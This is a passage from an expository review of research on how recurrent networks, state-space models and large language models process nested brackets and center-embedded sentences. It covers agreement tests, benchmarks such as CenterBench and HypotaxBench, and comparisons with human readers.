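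None of the pretrained language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested passed the test for any of the four languages, and GPT-5 still had trouble when it could reason before answering. The researchers suspect that the answer format was to blame, since the models had to write out the symbols that could legally follow each bracket.

### State-space models

A state-space layer updates its state by the rule

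hₜ = A(xₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where the multiplication is entry by entry. A controls how much of the old state remains and B adds new material. Both depend only on the current input xₜ. In the hand-built LSTM stack, the gates find the top of the stack by consulting the previous hidden state, and a state-space layer can't do this.

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* solves the problem with a second layer. The first layer counts open brackets. It keeps its full previous value and adds 1 for an opening bracket or −1 for a closing one. The second layer receives this count and the current bracket, and has one slot for each depth. An opening bracket overwrites the slot for its depth with its type, such as round or square, and a closing bracket leaves the slots unchanged.

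| Bracket | Depth | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | R | – | ) |
| [ | 2 | R | S | ] |
| ] | 1 | R | S | ) |
| ( | 2 | R | R | ) |
| ) | 1 | R | R | ) |
| ) | 0 | R | R | none |

After the third bracket, slot 2 still holds the square bracket, but the network reads slot 1 because the depth is 1. The number of units grows with m log k, as in the best recurrent constructions. The paper describes this as handling hierarchy without a stack, but whether the network has a stack is partly a matter of definition, since programmers often implement one as a row of slots and a counter.

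Mamba, a widely used state-space model, can represent every star-free language but can't tell whether an arbitrarily long string has an odd or even number of 1s. The values in A, which multiply the previous state, are never negative, so on a long run of 1s the output of each layer approaches a fixed value instead of alternating. An LSTM can do both, but bounded nesting requires only the ability to represent star-free languages.

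The prediction for brackets held in trained models. With eight bracket types and a nesting limit of ten, two-layer Mamba models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 brackets after training on shorter ones. A limit seems to matter more for Mamba than for transformers. On languages that require counting without a limit, including brackets of one type, Mamba learned to handle strings of the lengths it was trained on but did worse than transformers on longer ones.

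### Which designs need the limit

A depth limit makes nested brackets manageable for all these designs, so it gives recurrence no special advantage. If anything, recurrent networks need the limit more, because a state of fixed size and precision can't hold an unlimited stack, whereas a transformer still has every earlier bracket available. Yao and colleagues note that their two-layer network could handle even unlimited depth if it also received the string's length as an input, though they doubt that training would find this solution.

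Recurrent networks have an advantage in one part of the task, remembering the latest value of something while ignoring what follows. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* tests this by having models recall the last bit they were told to store. An LSTM learned to do this without error in about 500 training steps and Mamba in about 1,400, while transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000. The advantage comes from how recurrent networks update their state, and it would be just as useful in a language without nesting.

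## How language models handle nesting deeper than people can follow

People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and people rarely nest clauses more than one deep. A model that only reproduced the patterns in this text should therefore fail at about the depth where people do. In the first tests, transformers did worse than that, failing on sentences that people can follow. In later tests, when researchers showed models a few examples first or let them reason in writing, the models handled nesting well beyond human limits.

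### Three extra words

In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues gave transformers the agreement test that had defeated LSTMs. There were two kinds of sentence, both of degree 1:

- **Short:** The keys that the man holds are...
- **Long:** The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...

The researchers varied whether each noun was singular or plural. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

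On the short sentences, the largest GPT-2 got nearly every verb right. On the long ones, all four GPT-2 models did worse than chance on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they gave a higher probability to "hold" than to the correct "holds". The RoBERTa models also failed in this condition, and in the reverse one, where the inner verb's subject was plural and the other two nouns were singular. The GPT-2 models still did better than chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject.

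An LSTM can lose the information that "man" is singular because its state can store little information. A transformer can still access "man" when it reaches the verb, so a lack of storage can't explain the error. The models must have given too much weight to the plural nouns on either side.

A general preference for plural verbs probably contributed. All the GPT-2 models made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, even in short sentences. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the grammatically marked verb form causes more errors. The marked form is the singular in English, with its extra "s", and the plural in Italian, which would explain why Italian LSTMs had the opposite preference.

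### Examples before the test

The Italian students in the original experiment had practice and feedback, whereas GPT-2 had no instructions or examples. Lampinen argued in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) that this made the comparison unfair to the models.

Lampinen repeated the hardest part of the test, the inner verb of the long sentences, with two sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Without example sentences, the larger one also did worse than chance in two conditions. Lampinen then began each prompt with two correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Both contain only a short nested clause and share no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test.

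With these two sentences, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the trained students in every condition. With eight sentences, its error rate was below 10 per cent in every condition. The smaller Chinchilla model, a tenth of the size, also did better than the students.

Lampinen made the sentences harder in two ways. Adding two more plural phrases between the inner subject and its verb raised the larger model's error rate only modestly, to below 20 per cent. Adding another plural subject at the beginning, which raises the embedding degree to 2, caused more errors. Even so, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the students had in the hardest condition at degree 1. If the model had mainly been matching the verb with nearby nouns, the phrases next to the verb should have caused the most errors.

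The examples seem to help Chinchilla mainly by indicating that correct and fairly complex sentences will follow, more than by demonstrating nesting. Lampinen tested whether the examples had to be nested by using eight in which each subject got its verb before the next subject appeared. Chinchilla still did much better than the students in the hardest condition, and it improved a little more as nested examples replaced these. Models are also trained on jokes, hurried comments and other text full of agreement errors, so without such examples, little in the prompt indicates that careful grammar will follow.

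Lampinen also explains why the examples matter most for the hardest sentences. Suppose a model has a bias of 1 unit towards plural verbs, and its evidence for the singular is 3 units in an easy sentence and 0.5 in a hard one. After subtracting the bias, the singular is ahead by 2 in the easy sentence and behind by 0.5 in the hard one. If the examples raise the evidence in the hard sentence to 1.5, the model gets that sentence right too. The test records only which form is more probable, so a slight preference for the wrong form can cause errors in nearly every sentence of one type. A model can therefore score below chance even though it has processed some of the structure correctly.

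The students' results look weaker on closer inspection. Fifty-five of them completed the experiment, and each saw the plural–singular–plural condition only five times. On their first attempt after the practice block, they were not clearly better than chance. They seemed to make fewer errors with repetition, but the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063). If the trend is real, some of their advantage over the LSTMs came from practice during the experiment.

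The tests aren't equivalent even when both the students and Chinchilla get some practice. The students were tested in Italian and could report a mistake at any point up to the end of the sentence, while Chinchilla was tested in English and had to choose at the verb. Chinchilla had also been trained on far more text than any student had read. But two short practice sentences could hardly have taught it English agreement, so it must have learned most of what the test required in training.

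Linguists have long defended people in the same way, attributing their failures on nested clauses to performance rather than competence. Lampinen finds the distinction useful but notes the criticism that claims about competence are essentially unfalsifiable. With a model, researchers can at least search the training data. Lampinen found none of the test sentences there, and nothing that matched the pattern of the deepest ones, although the search may have missed similar structures.

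### GPT-4 at degrees 1 to 4

Hardt tested whether GPT-4 could work out who did what in sentences of up to degree 4, all with the same pattern as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". Hardt asked about either the innermost clause ("Who saw who?") or the next clause out ("Who hit who?"). The prompt included examples with answers, always of the same degree as the test sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 200 sentences.

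| Question | Examples | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost clause | 0 | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Innermost clause | 5 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Next clause out | 0 | – | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Next clause out | 5 | – | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| Next clause out | 25 | – | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |

In an informal survey, Hardt gave similar questions to nine people, who got 61 per cent right at degree 2 and 53 per cent at degree 3. GPT-4 did worse than this group when it was given no examples, but far better when it was given some.

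GPT-4's mistakes when it was given no examples suggest that it relied on word order. Hardt examined 30 wrong answers about the innermost clause, and 28 had the right subject but the wrong object. The subject comes directly before the verb, and the object is one noun further back. A model that had learned to take the noun nearest before the verb as the subject and the one before that as the object would answer every question about the innermost clause correctly, without analysing the rest of the sentence.

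For the next clause out, the model has to skip a noun and a verb. It could still do this by counting back a fixed number of words, so Hardt ran another test that mixed phrases like "the driver" with longer ones like "the happy teacher". With 20 examples, GPT-4 got 87, 99 and 60 per cent right at degrees 2, 3 and 4. These results rule out counting words, but the model could still have been counting nouns.

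More examples did not always help. At degree 4, accuracy on the next clause out fell from 84 to 69 per cent when Hardt increased the number of examples from 25 to 30. That drop is too large to be chance variation among 200 sentences, and a model with a settled rule should not be so sensitive to its examples.

GPT-4 was also poor at judging whether a verb was missing. Hardt mixed complete sentences with defective ones like those of Gibson and Thomas and asked which were grammatical. With ten examples, GPT-4 scored 84 per cent at degree 2, 67 at degree 3 and 59 at degree 4, where guessing would score 50. At degree 4, it could answer most questions about the innermost clause but could hardly tell complete sentences from defective ones. A model that paired every noun with a verb would have one noun left over in a defective sentence.

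Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, measured surprisal instead of asking the models for judgments. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical center-embedded sentences, but less sharply than native speakers do. Wang concludes that the models confuse rare constructions with ungrammatical ones. But a sentence's probability depends on its rarity as well as its grammar, so the lack of a sharp division doesn't show that a model can't tell rare sentences from ungrammatical ones.

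### Plausible and implausible sentences

A reader can often guess who did what without analysing the syntax, for example because dogs chase cats more often than the reverse. CenterBench, by Madhusudan and colleagues, measures how much models depend on such guesses. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences of degrees 1 to 6. Half the sentences are plausible, such as one in which a snake hisses at a bird, the bird sees a spider, and the spider catches a fly, which dies. In the other half, every noun has a verb that suits a different noun, so bicycles whistle and doctors deliver mail. A model that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both halves.

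Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models answered directly, average accuracy fell steadily from about 80 per cent at degree 1 to between 24 and 52 per cent at degree 6. Plausibility made little difference at degrees 1 and 2. From degree 3, the models did better on plausible sentences, and by degree 6 the gap was more than 9 percentage points.

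Those averages include questions that require more than syntax. One type is about the consequence of a noun's "involvement", and the expected answer is sometimes "none". The models answered 15 per cent of these correctly for plausible sentences and 20 per cent for implausible ones. The easiest questions, about what someone did and who did what to whom, are a better test of nesting. The table gives Claude's accuracy on them in per cent, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

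| Degree | Plausible, direct answer | Implausible, direct answer | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When Claude answered directly, its accuracy on implausible sentences dropped by more than half between degrees 1 and 6, while on plausible ones it dropped by less than a fifth. Much of its success on deep plausible sentences must therefore have come from knowing what spiders and birds usually do. (Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude over all degrees and question types. The mean gap is only about 8 points, so the median presumably ignores which half did better.)

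The verbs in the implausible half can also be harder to parse. One sentence ends with "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", so a reader has to work out where each verb ends and accept that one animal can "echolocate" another. Such verbs did little harm at degree 1, where Claude's accuracy was only 4 points lower than on the plausible half, but each added degree makes the row of verbs longer. Some of the widening gap may come from these harder verbs instead of from a growing reliance on meaning.

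Letting the models reason in writing nearly removed the decline. Claude's accuracy rose from 43 to 92 per cent on implausible sentences of degree 6, and from below 20 to about 60 per cent on the hardest questions. But written reasoning also introduced new errors. Claude and DeepSeek sometimes counted the nouns correctly, then wrote out doubts and settled on a wrong number. When asked who had read a mailman his rights, Gemini answered that nobody in the sentence had, although the syntax clearly pointed to a teacher. DeepSeek answered that question correctly after writing 3,498 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Claude after 601.

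The human data can't support a comparison at these depths. A pilot study with 24 volunteers used eight sentences, up to degree 4. For each sentence, three people answered six questions apiece. On plausible sentences, the volunteers got 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent right at degrees 1 to 4. Each figure is based on 18 answers about a single sentence, so the apparent improvement from degree 3 to 4 is a difference of six answers.

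### Later models and deeper writing

Madhusudan and colleagues presented CenterBench at a conference in March 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. The tested models' scores may not reflect the limits of current models.

Some stronger models did much better on the degree 2 sentences of Amouyal and colleagues, where people answered 32 per cent of questions correctly. GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason before answering, both scored 98 per cent. GPT-4.1, which does not reason first, scored 90 per cent. The prompts included example questions, but none of the examples contained nested sentences.

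Reasoning helped only some of the smaller models. It raised the score of one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 25 to 86 per cent, but lowered the smallest Qwen model's score from 52 to 25 per cent.

Part of the difference between GPT-5 and people comes from the procedure. People read one word at a time under time pressure and could not look back, while a transformer has the whole sentence available. The questions were also all about the innermost clause, so a model could have answered from the two nouns before the first verb.

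The strong models had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, as in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". With little reasoning, GPT-5 answered only 47 per cent of questions about them correctly. More reasoning raised its scores on the four types of garden-path sentence by 29 to 55 points. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses mostly demand working memory, which models have in abundance, whereas garden-path sentences require giving up an interpretation.

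HypotaxBench (2026) tests writing instead of comprehension, and its April 2026 results include newer models. Each model has to write a single coherent English sentence that is as syntactically deep as possible. The best sentences reach a depth of 30 to 40, compared with 19 for a sentence from Henry James's *The Ambassadors*.

This depth is the number of links in the longest chain from the main verb to another word, leaving out articles. It is a very poor measure of center-embedding, as three sentences with the same depth show.

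| Sentence | Longest chain | Depth | Embedding degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat | saw, dog, chased, cat, ate, rat | 5 | 0 |
| The man who saw the dog that chased the cat sat down | sat, man, saw, dog, chased, cat | 5 | 1 |
| The rat the cat the dog bit chased died | died, rat, chased, cat, bit, dog | 5 | 2 |

A model can therefore reach a depth of 30 by adding one relative clause after another at the end of a sentence. HypotaxBench also counts clauses inside clauses. Its figures range from 2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 24 for Qwen 3.5-122B, and most of the nesting comes from relative clauses. This count doesn't show how many clauses interrupt the one that contains them, either. Blasi and colleagues used a similar count and found clauses up to 20 levels deep in ordinary text.

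James was also not competing, whereas each model in HypotaxBench is told that it is up against other models and famous novelists. It gets five attempts and is then asked to beat its own best sentence. The model Grok reached a depth of 19, the same as James, with a plain instruction and 38 with the competitive one. A small automatic parser produces the scores. It occasionally gets very long sentences badly wrong, and HypotaxBench rejects any parse deeper than 40 as a probable mistake.

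### Giving models less memory

If models can follow deep nesting because they have more memory than people, reducing that memory should make their errors more like people's. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews the evidence for this. Psychologists use a model's surprisal to predict how long people spend reading each word. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave better estimates of reading times. Since then, better predictors have given worse estimates, and the strongest models now predict the next word better than people do.

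Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory for facts and phrases. Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. The second is short-term memory for the text itself. A transformer can access the exact words of the text, no matter how far back they appear.

Nested clauses provide some of the evidence on short-term memory. Ordinary surprisal from GPT-2 doesn't predict how people slow down at the last verb of a doubly nested sentence, but surprisal combined with Hahn and colleagues' model of forgetting does. Larger versions of GPT-2 with full memory gave the same predictions as the medium-sized one, so the model's size didn't cause the mismatch.

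Hahn and colleagues also tried a different kind of forgetting, compressing the whole context into a limited number of bits instead of deleting individual words. This did not produce the human pattern. A recurrent network also compresses its context into a fixed-size state, so having such a state is not enough to make a model fail as people do.

For ordinary reading, the case for limiting memory is weaker. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, trained small transformers with four kinds of limit built into their attention:

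- **Distance:** every word of distance lowers a word's attention score by a fixed amount. If the amount is 0.5, a word six places back loses 3 units, which multiplies its weight by about a twentieth before the weights are rescaled.
- **Window:** each layer sees only the last two, three or five words.
- **Forgetting:** every word in between multiplies the weight by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor depends on the word, so some words interfere more than others.
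- **Competition:** a word that attracts attention leaves less for the words before it.

The researchers compared the models' surprisal with six collections of English reading times. The last two limits, which depend on what the intervening words are, fit best. Interference theories of memory predict a difference in this direction, but none of the limits fit significantly better than unrestricted attention.

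The results contradict Oh and Linzen less than they may seem to. The models had only two or four layers and were trained on at most 2 billion tokens. Oh and Linzen note that transformers develop very accurate short-term memory only after considerable training, so these models may have had little excess memory to lose. The reading times also come from ordinary text, such as novels, stories and editorials, where deeply nested clauses hardly ever occur.

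Another approach is to give an unmodified model a second task. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". A model had to solve the sums and then say whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. People under mental load tend to replace an absurd meaning, such as a cocktail blending a bartender, with a sensible one.

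Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, made the same kind of error more often when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which still got nearly everything right. The other four models did about equally badly whether or not they had to solve the sums, so the clutter in the sentence was enough to cause their errors.

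The people in the study showed a similar trend. Their accuracy was 2.5 points higher for plausible than for implausible sentences when they had only the sentence to process, and 6.4 points higher when they also had sums to solve. Only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for the analysis, and Emura and Sugawara did not test the difference statistically.

The sums probably didn't reduce the models' memory. A transformer keeps every word available whatever else it has to do, so arithmetic can't remove "cocktail" from memory. The sums may instead have made it harder for the models to pick out the sentence or to divide the work between two tasks. None of the sentences had center-embedded clauses, so the experiment didn't test whether a second task would reduce the depth of nesting a model can follow.

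### What lets models go deeper

Lappin attributes the advantage of language models on nested agreement largely to their greater capacity for retaining content. Capacity must help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model also has to match each verb with the right stored noun. Chinchilla had the same access to earlier words with and without the two example sentences, but without them it did worse than chance in the hardest conditions. GPT-4 had every word of Hardt's degree 4 sentences available and still did little better than chance at judging whether they were grammatical.

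Written reasoning makes that much easier, because a model can remove one clause at a time:

1. The rat the cat the dog bit chased died. The dog bit the cat.
2. The rat the cat chased died. The cat chased the rat.
3. The rat died.

At each step, the model only has to match the first verb with the two nouns before it, and the text it has written keeps the results. A sentence of degree 6 takes more steps than one of degree 2, but no step is harder than the others. This would explain why Claude's accuracy barely fell with depth when it reasoned in writing. Miller and Chomsky expected pencil and paper to help people in the same way, so the comparable human experiment would let participants take notes.

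A model that answers directly has to do all the matching within a fixed number of layers. Yao and colleagues' construction removes one level of brackets per layer, so a transformer that worked this way would have a maximum depth of nesting it could handle. The gradual fall in CenterBench scores looks more like a procedure becoming less reliable with each level than a sudden limit, although averaging over many sentences could hide a sudden drop.

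Models don't always write as much reasoning as a problem requires. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models an invented context-free grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. The grammars had up to about 500 rules of each kind. In theory, a transformer can solve every such problem if the length of its written reasoning grows in proportion to the size of the grammar and faster than the length of the string.

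Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all, including o3, fell to near chance on the larger ones. As the problems got harder, the reasoning models eventually wrote less and switched from applying the rules to guessing. They evidently had a general method but stopped using it. Sentences of degree 6 have only seven nouns and one repeated pattern, so they are much easier than these problems.

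Few of these tests show what a model can do at a depth absent from its training data. *Understanding LLM Failures* recommends testing whether a model can handle both deeper nesting and different sentence patterns than those in its training data. Hardt's prompts included examples with correct answers at the tested depth, and the training text of most models probably includes linguists' discussions of the example sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. Lampinen cites better-controlled work on invented tasks, in which transformers handled nesting a few levels deeper than any they had trained on.

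Testing models on new sentence patterns matters as much as testing them at new depths. In Hardt's sentences and in CenterBench, the last noun is always the subject of the first verb, the second-to-last noun the subject of the second verb, and so on outwards. A model that had learned only this rule could answer every question about who did what, at any depth. The rule fails on "The rat that the cat that chased the dog bit died", which also has degree 2, because the first verb is "chased" and the last noun is "dog", but the cat did the chasing. Neither set contains sentences of this kind.
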